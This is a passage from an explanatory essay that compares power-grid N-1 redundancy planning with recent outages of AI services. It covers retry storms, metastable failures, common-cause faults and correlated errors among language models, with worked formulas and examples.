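On July 19, maintenance again made one replica in one region unavailable. It supported an internal identity service. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the region's remaining database capacity was "not sufficient to handle the full workload," a much clearer explanation than the February one. Queries slowed or failed, and the loss of useful caches put more load on other services. Automatic failover moved too little traffic out of the region, so protective controls began rejecting requests, a form of load shedding.

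Starting at 7:08 a.m. Pacific time, some ChatGPT users could not load or continue their conversations, and some requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed. Engineers began redirecting traffic by hand at 7:46, 38 minutes into the 57-minute outage, and service fully recovered at 8:05.

Other regions had healthy capacity to receive that traffic, so the shortage was local, and n in the sizing formula should count only the replicas that can take over automatically. In the system Zhang described, replicas and the programs that use them stay in the same region because connections between regions can be slow and expensive. If a region has three replicas, each has to stay below 67% of its limit, because dozens more running elsewhere would not help, just as line C's spare capacity did not help line A.

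The primary database must send a record of each change to every replica, so each replica added to a region gives the primary more work. Zhang wrote that OpenAI could not keep adding replicas indefinitely without overloading the primary. OpenAI was testing a system in which some replicas pass the changes on to others, which could support more than a hundred replicas.

Both outages began with maintenance, which should be easier to survive than an unexpected failure. If OpenAI knew the maintenance was coming, it could have moved traffic out of the region first, much as a grid operator prepares for repairs.

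The remedies OpenAI announced in July, like those in February, included better automatic routing between regions and better control of retries. The important addition was "explicit validation that services can withstand the loss of a database replica." Grid operators check this by simulation. A provider can test it more directly by taking a replica out of service at a busy time, with engineers ready to restore it. OpenAI's promise suggests that such tests were not yet routine for this service.

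The same kind of check would have helped again two days later, on July 21, when unintended maintenance reduced the backup capacity of a database that OpenAI needed for logins. The provider then restarted the database twice, which prevented new logins for about 22 minutes the first time and ten the second. Users who had already signed in could carry on. OpenAI (2026) promised stronger alerts for reduced backup capacity. On the grid, the loss of a backup would have triggered a new assessment.

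These outages do not show that spare replicas are ineffective. OpenAI did not name the databases involved, so the outages may not have involved the one Zhang wrote about, which he reported was available 99.999% of the time. Companies also rarely publish a report when a replica fails and the others take over smoothly, though this presumably happens often with nearly 50 replicas and regular maintenance. The February and July reports are better evidence that a company can adopt the policy and still fail to keep enough spare capacity in every region.

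### Losing the connection to a region

The sizing formula also applies to regions. If three equal regions share the work, each should run at no more than 67% of its capacity. But spare machines in another region help only if the service and its data are already there and the network can carry the extra traffic.

On July 23, 2026, routine work by one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers affected more network devices than intended and removed some of the routes into and out of a region. Requests between OpenAI's services failed or timed out. Engineers began shifting traffic away from the region after about 65 minutes, and the provider restored its connections by 11:26 a.m. Pacific time. The provider's automatic defenses against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, then switched on in additional regions and blocked more of OpenAI's traffic. Services did not fully recover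 until 2:26 p.m., six hours and 42 minutes after the trouble began.

OpenAI (2026) reported no shortage of accelerators in the other regions. Its remedies included running critical services in more regions and planning capacity for the private network links between them. These links are like transmission lines in a power grid, because idle machines in one region can't replace lost capacity in another without them.

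### Shortages with nothing broken

Some AI outages begin without any machine failing. On January 21, 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had errors and slow responses for about 86 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) attributes the problem to allocating too little computing capacity to meet demand, and engineers fixed it by adding more.

An outage a week earlier was closer to a contingency because capacity was lost, although Anthropic's own software release caused the loss. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that the January 14 release temporarily reduced the company's serving capacity. Engineers reversed the release, and service returned to normal within about four hours.

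OpenAI's February 10 shortage involved both lost capacity and high demand. Engineers had earlier moved some of the servers that ran its GPT-5.2 model for paying customers, and the server group had not fully regained its capacity, so it had what OpenAI (2026) called "less headroom than expected" when the morning's traffic arrived. Conversations failed at a higher rate for about 105 minutes. Engineers shed load, turned off some retries, and brought in more servers.

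Some of the servers they borrowed from other customer tiers briefly made matters worse because their configuration was incompatible. This limits the first premise. Two replicas of the same model can replace each other, but a server set up for another model or tier may need new weights or different settings first. A company with plenty of accelerators can therefore run short of replicas of one model, so it has to count headroom separately for each group of servers that can share work.

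The N-1 rule is meant for lost components and cannot guarantee enough capacity for every level of demand, but it can give early warning of a shortage. Ten replicas running at 95% of their combined capacity look healthy to users, even though they have already passed the 90% limit for surviving the loss of one. An operator who watched that limit would know to add capacity or accept less traffic before demand reached 100%. After the July 30 shortage, OpenAI promised to maintain and validate reserve capacity before and after moving servers.

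Rapid growth makes such checks urgent. Zhang wrote in January 2026 that the load on OpenAI's PostgreSQL database had grown more than tenfold in a year. At a steady tenfold a year, demand rises by half in about nine weeks. Three replicas that started at their 67% limit would then need all their capacity for ordinary traffic, unless the company had added capacity. If demand for electricity grew by 2% a year, the same increase would take about 20 years.

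## Where the load goes after a failure

When line B fails in the three-line example, a fixed 5/7 of its flow moves to line A. An AI service has no fixed fraction; the load balancer's rules determine where a failed replica's requests go. The number of requests can also change, because programs resend failed requests and a cache (a store of recent results) may stop handling requests it used to answer.

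A load balancer can choose which replica gets each request, so it can spread load evenly, but one wrong setting can make it overload a few machines while the rest are nearly idle.

### Too much traffic for a few machines

Suppose ten replicas can each handle 100 requests per second, and total demand is 500. The service could lose half of its replicas and still meet demand. But if a faulty rule sends 60% of the traffic to two replicas, those two get 150 requests per second each, while the other eight get 25 each.

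When all power lines are in service, the largest total load they can carry is the smallest value of R/s for any line, where R is the line's rating and s is its share of the flow. The same formula works for replicas. With an even split, each replica's share is 10% and the total limit is 1,000 requests per second. The faulty rule raises two of the shares to 30%, which lowers the limit to 333, well below demand, although no replica has failed.

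Losing one of ten equal replicas raises the load on each of the others by 11%. The faulty rule instead triples the load on two of them, an increase the N-1 rule does not provide for.

Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes two incidents on January 12 and 13, 2026, that lasted about two hours in total. The company's inference servers, which run its models, had mismatched settings, so the load balancer divided traffic unevenly and overloaded some of them.

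On July 14, a change to how OpenAI routed ChatGPT's web traffic had much the same effect. It sent far more traffic than intended to "a smaller subset of available capacity" (OpenAI, 2026). For about 40 minutes, some users could not load ChatGPT, sign in or start a conversation. Service recovered about a minute after engineers reversed the change at 5:18 p.m. Pacific time, which suggests that OpenAI had enough capacity throughout.

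OpenAI promised to limit how much traffic a staged change can move at once, and to show engineers the likely impact of a risky routing change before they confirm it. This preview would be close to the grid's contingency analysis, but it would test the engineers' next action instead of the next failure.

Automated systems at OpenAI assign computing capacity to its models. Some time before March 4, 2026, a circuit breaker (here, software that halts an operation when something looks wrong) had paused part of this work. According to OpenAI (2026), other systems kept queuing changes during the pause, based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took several inference engines, the programs that run the models, out of service together. API errors rose for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned capacity by hand. GPT-4o mini was the worst affected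 of the major models.

A reserve for one lost engine might have covered any single change in that queue. The grid's N-1-1 tests allow operators time to readjust between losses, but this batch left none. OpenAI said it would add safeguards to stop queued changes from running in large batches after a long pause.

### How 430 requests per second become 823

Even when the load balancer works perfectly, retries can make the load much larger after a failure than before it. If five replicas can each handle 100 requests per second, the N-1 limit is 400, so a demand of 430 already exceeds it.

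One replica now fails. The other four can answer 400 requests per second, so 30 of the 430 arriving each second fail. If the programs that sent those 30 gave up, the load would stay at 430. Suppose instead that they retry a second later, up to three times. In the next second the replicas receive 460 requests and 60 fail. The load then rises to 490 and 520, and keeps growing until enough requests run out of retries.

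To find where it settles, let D be the demand, C the number of requests the replicas can answer per second, and f the share of attempts that fail. A request fails for good only if all four attempts fail, which happens with probability f⁴ if every attempt has the same chance. The requests that eventually succeed must match what the replicas can answer:

D(1 − f⁴) = C

With D = 430 and C = 400, f is about 0.514. The offered load, which counts every attempt, is

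L = D(1 + f + f² + f³) ≈ 823 requests per second

Retries raise the number of attempts to nearly twice the real demand, and more than half of all attempts fail. The service still answers 400 requests per second, the same as it would without retries, and 7% of users' requests fail for good in either case.

Engineers use retries because they work well against brief, random faults. If 1% of attempts fail independently, four attempts reduce the failure rate to one in 100 million. During an overload, failures are not independent because the attempts compete for the same replicas.

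When several layers of a system each retry failed requests, the attempts multiply. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's reliability guidance, describes a case where a user's browser, the server it talks to and a second server behind that one each make up to four attempts. One click can then produce 4³ = 64 attempts on an overloaded database. This may help explain why OpenAI promised better control of retries after both of its outages that began with the loss of a database replica.

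If the fifth replica comes back, the overload in the example soon ends. The service can then answer 500 requests per second, at least 70 more than the new demand, so the extra traffic disappears within about six seconds. This assumes the replicas do no work on requests they fail to answer.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Failed requests use up capacity too. Google gives the example of a request that waits in a queue for 11 seconds, although the program that sent it gave up after 10. If the server processes it anyway, nobody uses the answer, and the program may already have sent another request.

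Let w be the work a replica spends on a failed attempt, as a fraction of the work of answering a request. The total work per second is then

D[1 − f⁴ + w(f + f² + f³ + f⁴)]

The term 1 − f⁴ covers the requests that eventually succeed, and the term multiplied by w covers all the failed attempts. An overload can sustain itself if this total reaches the replicas' full capacity at some f above zero, because the retries then keep the replicas busy enough to cause the failures that lead to more retries.

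Suppose w is a quarter, and the load is 823 requests per second when the fifth replica returns. The five replicas can answer only about 392 of these, because failed attempts take up the rest of their time. Since demand is 430, the backlog grows. The load eventually settles at about 1,340 requests per second, of which the service answers about 219. Roughly half of users' requests fail for good, even though all five replicas are healthy and could together handle the real demand. If engineers turned off the retries, the service would recover quickly.

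The cost of a failed attempt therefore determines how much headroom the service needs if it is to recover without help. For five healthy replicas with a combined capacity of 500, the formula gives these limits:

| Work spent on a failed attempt | Highest demand at which recovery is certain |
|---|---|
| None | 500 per second |
| A quarter of an answer | 415 per second |
| Half of an answer | 250 per second |
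| As much as an answer | 125 per second |

The N-1 limit of 400 is low enough in the first two rows and much too high in the others. It would have prevented this overload, because losing one replica at 400 requests per second doesn't trigger retries. But retries could begin if two replicas failed for a minute or demand briefly jumped. If a failed attempt takes as much computation as an answer, the service would then have to run at no more than 25% of its capacity to guarantee recovery.

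Limiting retries is usually cheaper. Google recommends that programs wait longer after each failure and vary the wait randomly so that they don't all retry at once. It also suggests a retry budget, such as 60 retries per minute for each process. If retries added at most 10% to ordinary traffic, the load in the example would never exceed 473 requests per second, which the five restored replicas could handle.

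*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for overloads like this one, in which a system does very little useful work and stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone. Its examples are simplified versions of failures at Facebook. The paper calls a system stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload, and vulnerable if it works normally but a large enough trigger could cause a metastable failure. When a failed attempt takes a quarter as much work as an answer, the five replicas are vulnerable at any demand between 415 and 500.

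Bronson and colleagues asserted that the pattern was common but gave no data on how often it occurs. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, looked for it in hundreds of public incident reports and also studied a case at Twitter. They found

- 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade
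- retries keeping the overload going in more than half of the public cases
- mistakes by engineers, such as faulty configuration changes, or undetected bugs behind about 45% of the triggers, and load spikes in about 35% of incidents
- outages that most often lasted four to ten hours, with one lasting more than three days.

The search covered only failures serious enough for a public report, so it probably overstates how long a typical failure lasts. Some reports lacked detail, so Huang and colleagues had to judge whether the overload had sustained itself. Still, two of their conclusions bear directly on headroom. A loss of capacity can start a metastable failure without any rise in demand, and vulnerability is a matter of degree that depends on the trigger's size and duration.

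Lost capacity can also keep a failure going. Google describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests per second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will probably not help, because each server that restarts immediately receives far more than its share of requests and crashes again. If only 10% of the servers are healthy at any moment, the load may have to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the service can recover.

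### Spare capacity that disappears with a cache

Caches make the required reserve even larger. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache in front of it that answers 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 per second. But if the cache fails or restarts empty, the database receives all 3,000.

A strict N-1 rule would count the cache as a component that can fail, so it would require a database ten times as large, and the cache would then save the company little. Google warns that engineers sometimes add a cache to make a service faster and later find that the service cannot run without it. Google also suggests raising traffic slowly after a restart, so that the cache can fill before the full load arrives.

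In the talk *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024), who co-wrote both earlier papers, says that systems cannot always stay out of the vulnerable state and that it is naive to rely on their doing so. Huang and colleagues note that operators run systems in the vulnerable state all the time because it is much more efficient.

Even a service with a large reserve can fail if some requests take too long. In another of Google's examples, ten servers have a total of 1,000 worker threads, each of which handles one request at a time. The servers receive 1,000 requests per second, and each request takes a tenth of a second, so only 100 threads are busy. Then a fault makes 5% of requests hang until a 100-second deadline. Those 50 requests per second would need 5,000 threads, five times as many as exist, and about 80% of all requests would fail.

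The service had been using 10% of its threads, far below the limit any N-1 rule would set. A one-second deadline would have prevented the problem by limiting the stuck requests to 50 threads.

Researchers have since begun to predict these failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulations and imitation services to find the conditions in which a simple but realistic service becomes vulnerable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses mathematics to establish which queue sizes, request rates and retry policies allow retry storms. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) presents a simple general model that can predict whether a system has metastable states. These methods could eventually give software engineers something like the grid's contingency analysis, though a large AI service has many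 more interacting parts than the examples in these papers, and its engineers change those parts often.

The underlying problem also occurs outside software. On the power grid, for example, motors can deepen a voltage collapse. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, praised the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated how new its subject was, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew of similar problems.

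### Protection that makes a failure spread

At Niagara in 1965, relays disconnected healthy lines because they were set too low for the new flows. Automatic protection also prolonged OpenAI's regional network outage of July 23, 2026, when the infrastructure provider's defenses against denial-of-service attacks blocked OpenAI's traffic in more regions.

OpenAI did not explain what triggered the provider's network defenses. Returning or rerouted traffic may have looked like an attack, which can also arrive as a sudden flood of requests. The provider had already repaired the original fault, so recovery depended on it lifting the blocks and raising its network limits. OpenAI later asked for faster, better-targeted defenses and clearer warnings when traffic approaches a limit. It also planned to practice recovering from the loss of a region, including the effects of broad network defenses.

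Idle machines in other regions could not help with this second wave of errors because the defenses were blocking the traffic that would have reached those machines. A test that removed one region but left out the response of the automatic defenses would have missed the problem.

### A blackout on lightly loaded lines

On April 28, 2025, a cascade on the Spanish grid cut off power to about 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and a small part of France. It spread through rising voltage, not overloaded lines. As the voltage rose, relays disconnected generators to protect them, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its summary of the panel's final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), calls the event the first of its kind.

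Spare line capacity can contribute to high voltage because a transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. As Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), the amount it produces depends on the voltage, which stays fairly steady, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. The net amount a line absorbs is roughly

XI² − BV²

where X is its reactance, I the current, V the voltage, and B a measure of its capacitance. A busy line therefore tends to lower the voltage and a quiet one tends to raise it.

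For example, a line might produce 60 megavars (the unit of reactive power on large grids) at any load and absorb 100 at full load, for a net absorption of 40. At half load it absorbs a quarter as much, 25, so it supplies a net 35. If an operator splits the full load between two such lines, the pair supplies 70 megavars where the single line absorbed 40. The lines have ample headroom, but other equipment has to absorb an extra 110 megavars to keep the voltage unchanged. For this reason, operators often switch off some lines at night so that the remaining ones carry more.

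Spanish operators did the opposite shortly before the blackout. Starting at 12:03 p.m., the grid's power and voltage oscillated during two periods. To damp the oscillations, operators reconnected ten lines and reduced exports to France, which helped but also left many lines more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

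At 12:32, large wind and solar plants began to reduce their combined output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules at the time required these plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less just as the voltage was rising. Albustami and Taha, in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), estimate the drop in absorption at about 100 megavars.

At 12:32:57, a relay near Granada disconnected a transformer because of high voltage. The plants behind it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars. Without them the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and within another two seconds it lost 928 MW more across several provinces. Spain and Portugal then fell out of step with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:24, less than 90 seconds after the first losses, they had lost their last connection to France and the grid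 had collapsed.

Bialek concludes that automatic load shedding made the overvoltage worse. Its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, in which disconnecting customers restores the balance. Here, it disconnected customers whose loads were absorbing reactive power and further reduced the load on the lines. However, the investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

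More spare line capacity would probably not have prevented the Iberian blackout. Damian Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, said even doubling Spain's connections to other countries would not have stopped it, according to *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says* (2025), a Reuters story in The Sun (Malaysia).

Light loading contributed to the 2025 Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, lists lower line loading among the causes of the voltage rise. In *The overvoltage-driven blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on 28th April 2025*, Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez (2026) also blame a lightly loaded network in central and southern Spain, along with too few conventional generators there that could absorb reactive power. But the panel found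 a combination of causes, so heavier loading alone might not have prevented the blackout. The blackout also doesn't show that the N-1 rule caused the light loading, because mild weather, local generation and the response to the oscillations all affected the flows.

The grid was short of a different kind of headroom, reactive power reserve. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve could have prevented the cascade. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected, and people had to switch in the rest by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. The spare steam capacity in 1965 was also too slow to help.

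Some relays were also set to act too early. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt network near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts just before the first large loss, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. Relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on its local network, where it can be higher. The panel found that some were set below the required limits. Portugal, whose larger wind and solar plants help control voltage, had no similar problem until the collapse spread from Spain.

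Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, wrote that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion." It has an interest in that conclusion, and in April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into the operator and several power companies. The sequence did involve far more than one failure. But the usual N-1 simulation would also have been a poor guide to the danger, because it checks line flows and transmission voltages after the grid has settled. Albustami and Taha point out that it does not check whether a relay inside a power plant will act before then.

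Their alternative calculates the voltage at every such relay after each possible event, including an operator's decision to reconnect a line, and predicts which relays will act next. On a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points and the same weaknesses as Spain's, it identified the event that started the cascade. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) also calculates how much fast reactive reserve a grid needs to prevent such a cascade, where to place it, and how quickly it must respond.

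An AI provider could test its service in a similar way. The test would start by removing one replica and adding up the capacity of the others. It would also have to include retries, empty caches, automatic defenses and the engineers' planned changes, and follow the load until the service either recovered or settled into a lasting failure.

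## Faults shared by every copy

Removing one replica tests whether the others can carry its load, assuming they still work. When hardware wears out, they usually do, because each power supply or memory chip wears at its own pace. Two machines bought on the same day rarely fail in the same minute. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* starts from the view, generally accepted by engineers, that wear causes independent failures. This independence is why a second unit can make hardware so much more reliable, but software failures may not be independent.

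Identical copies of a program have the same bugs, which are there from the start rather than developing through wear. A bug may do no harm until a particular input, date or level of load triggers it. Suppose a badly formed request crashes a replica. The program that sent it tries again, the load balancer passes the request to a healthy replica, and that one crashes too. With three retries, one request could crash four replicas. A faulty update can do more damage because it may reach every replica at once.

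When several components fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such a failure violates the N-1 rule's third premise, that the cause of the loss does not also affect the surviving components.

### How little sharing it takes

A simple formula, the beta-factor model, shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each of two units fails with probability q, and a share β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is about

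βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If q is 1%, and q also stands for the fraction of the year that a unit is out of service, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that both units fail | Time with neither unit working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | About 1 hour a year |
| 1% | 0.02% | About 2 hours a year |
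| 10% | 0.11% | About 9 hours a year |
| 100% | 1% | About 88 hours a year |

If one failure in a hundred has a common cause, double failures are twice as likely as they would be if all failures were independent. If one in ten does, they are 11 times as likely, and common causes account for more than 90% of them.

A third identical unit then adds little protection. If failures were independent, it would cut the chance of losing every unit from 0.01% to 0.0001%. With β at 10%, it cuts that chance only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because the shared cause disables the third unit too. The AWS formula for spare units assumes independence, so it can make a service with many identical replicas look far safer than it is.

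The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, when a real one may disable only some. It also needs a value for β, and shared failures may be too rare for a company to estimate it well. But it shows why a company with several replicas may gain more from reducing β than from buying another replica.

### One change in hundreds of clusters

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of machines around the world and manages each cluster with software called Kubernetes. On December 11, 2024, engineers added a telemetry service to collect measurements that would help them spot reliability problems. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains how the new service took down all of the company's products.

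The new service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane, the part that makes changes to the cluster. Each request also took more work to process in a larger cluster. If that work grew in proportion to the number of machines, a cluster with ten times as many machines put about 100 times the load on its control plane. Spare machines in a cluster would therefore have made the problem worse. The control planes failed in most of the large clusters.

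The machines that ran the models could have kept working without a control plane, but services used DNS to find one another's network addresses, and DNS depended on the control plane. All OpenAI services were badly degraded or unavailable for at least part of the time between 3:16 and 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, but they could not remove the telemetry service because the control planes were too overloaded to accept the command. They first had to shrink clusters, block some of the traffic, and add control-plane capacity.

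Two configuration changes caused similar trouble in the summer of 2026. On June 2, one of them made an internal service keep opening connections to a backend that several products shared, which used up capacity they all needed. For about two and a quarter hours, some API requests were slow to start and some ChatGPT users could not log in. OpenAI (2026) reported that Codex also rejected some customers' requests as if they had sent too many, because the system that counts requests was unhealthy. A customer could have used ChatGPT as a backup for Codex without knowing that both relied on the same backend.

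On July 25, a configuration update changed request routing in a way that was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use. The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, so logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Engineers reversed the update after about 51 minutes and tried to block its reuse, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system. An automated process then reinstalled the configuration, causing another 34 minutes of errors, according to OpenAI (2026).

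More replicas would not have helped on July 25, because each one would have needed the same user data and failed to get it in the same way. The earlier outages that began with a lost database replica were different, because healthy replicas remained and the main question was whether they had enough spare capacity.

### Changing one part at a time

A staged rollout sends a change to a small group of machines first, often called a canary, and continues only if those machines stay healthy. This fits well with the N-1 rule because it turns a common-cause failure into an ordinary contingency, provided that someone notices the fault before the next stage begins. Suppose a service runs in three regions and has enough headroom to lose one. If engineers update one region at a time, a bad change disables only that region, and the service survives. Updating all three together would disable them all,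 which the headroom can't cover.

OpenAI's telemetry service passed a test in a separate staging cluster, which was too small to reveal the fault. Engineers then applied the change to every cluster between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the DNS records, so services could still find one another for up to 20 minutes after a control plane had failed. The first alerts came at 3:13, 22 minutes into the 29-minute rollout. If engineers had updated one large cluster and waited an hour, they would probably have found the problem while the others were still healthy.

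Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, an engineer's commentary, notes that a canary can miss faults that appear only under full load, even if it handles real users' requests. It adds that a gradual rollout makes faults harder to detect. If a change breaks every request on 1% of the machines, the error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, so engineers need to compare the updated machines with the rest instead of watching the overall rate.

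After the December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised phased rollouts for all infrastructure configuration changes. After June 2, 2026, it promised to strengthen its canary deployments and rollout controls, and after July 25 it promised to extend testing to catch faults before a change reached all users. Some changes may still have bypassed the phased process, or the stages may have been too short to reveal the faults, but OpenAI did not say which.

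A staged rollout doesn't protect against an old bug that every copy already has. If a new kind of request, or a date the program handles wrongly, triggers the bug in every copy, only a spare without the bug will help.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

One way to get such a spare is N-version programming, proposed in 1978. Several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions failed independently, a wrong majority would be very unlikely.

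Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to analyze simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

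Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The average hides large differences between pairs. Knight and Leveson's figures show how program 20, from Irvine, would have served as a spare for three of the programs from Virginia:

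| Program that needs a spare | Its failures in a million tests | Tests on which program 20 also failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,149 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2,297 | 325 | 2 |
| 8 | 323 | 323 | 0.3 |

Program 20 was an excellent spare for program 6 but useless for program 8, because it failed every test that program 8 failed. It shared about 150 times as many failures with program 3 as independence predicts, yet it still passed 86% of the tests that program 3 failed. Nothing about the programmers would have revealed these differences, since those in each pair worked at different universities on opposite sides of the country.

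About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes more easily and leave the common ones behind. If so, debugging would lower q but raise β in the beta-factor model.

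The programs had at most about 1,000 lines each, and most of the students had less than a year of outside programming experience. Supporters of N-version programming also criticized the experiment, though Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms were inaccurate. But the 1986 paper rejected the assumption of independence only for this problem. It warned against relying on that assumption where lives were at stake, and accepted that several versions might still be better than one.

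Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the very low failure rates the most critical systems require. Measuring how often two such versions fail together would take an impractical amount of testing, because each should almost never fail.

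Cost used to be the main objection to N-version programming, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Now that AI can write programs cheaply, people are experimenting with the method again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification, using AI coding agents in place of students, and found that groups of AI-written versions were, on average, more reliable than single programs.

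### Whether different language models make different mistakes

A company that uses a language model can rent a different one from another provider, which is far easier than commissioning a second program. This would have helped on July 25, since OpenAI's competitors did not receive OpenAI's configuration. But two providers may still depend on the same cloud company or software library. *SoK* warns that such dependencies can create "common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations."

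Mistakes are harder to escape by switching providers, because language models learn from overlapping text and may pick up the same misconceptions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two large sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

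Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after controlling for company and, where known, architecture. This resembles Knight and Leveson's idea about debugging, since the questions that accurate models still get wrong may be the ones that mislead almost everyone.

Agreement between two wrong models doesn't show how often both are wrong, which is what matters for a spare. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both fail with probability

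p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

When the two error rates are equal and small, this gives almost the same answer as the beta-factor model with ρ in place of β.

Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to 15 models from five families to measure how often two models would accept the same false claim. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%). Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest depended on how often each model was wrong, so a less accurate model from another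 family can be a worse spare than a more accurate one from the same family.

Larger groups of models also have fewer independent opinions than members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

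where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 51 may have had no clear answer, because Kohli drew a third of the 1,000 from the items that had divided human annotators most and counted the majority's answer as correct. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

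The chance that all the spares fail together may be even higher than these correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that accounted for the correlation between every pair of models predicted that this would happen on 2.3%. Correlations between pairs miss some of what the whole group shares, just as checking each pair of power lines might miss a storm that brings them all down.

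Because seventeen is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Faults in the tests may also account for some shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four of its models missed the same six of 46 science questions, and it lists flawed questions as one possible reason.

### What an imperfect spare is worth

A spare model can be useful even if its errors are correlated with the first model's. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of tasks. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of tasks. With a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong on about 3.3%. The second model could still handle about two-thirds of the tasks that the first gets wrong, while a copy that always gave the same answers could handle none of them.

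Chen's measurements also show how much a varied group can add. On a hard multiple-choice test, the best of 15 models answered 85% of questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 97%. At least one other model therefore answered correctly on four-fifths of the questions that the best one missed.

Using that knowledge is much harder. On an easier mix of tests, Chen tried four routers, programs that choose which model should answer each question. The best achieved only 9% of the possible improvement, which could have been due to chance. The questions gave the routers little indication of which model would be right.

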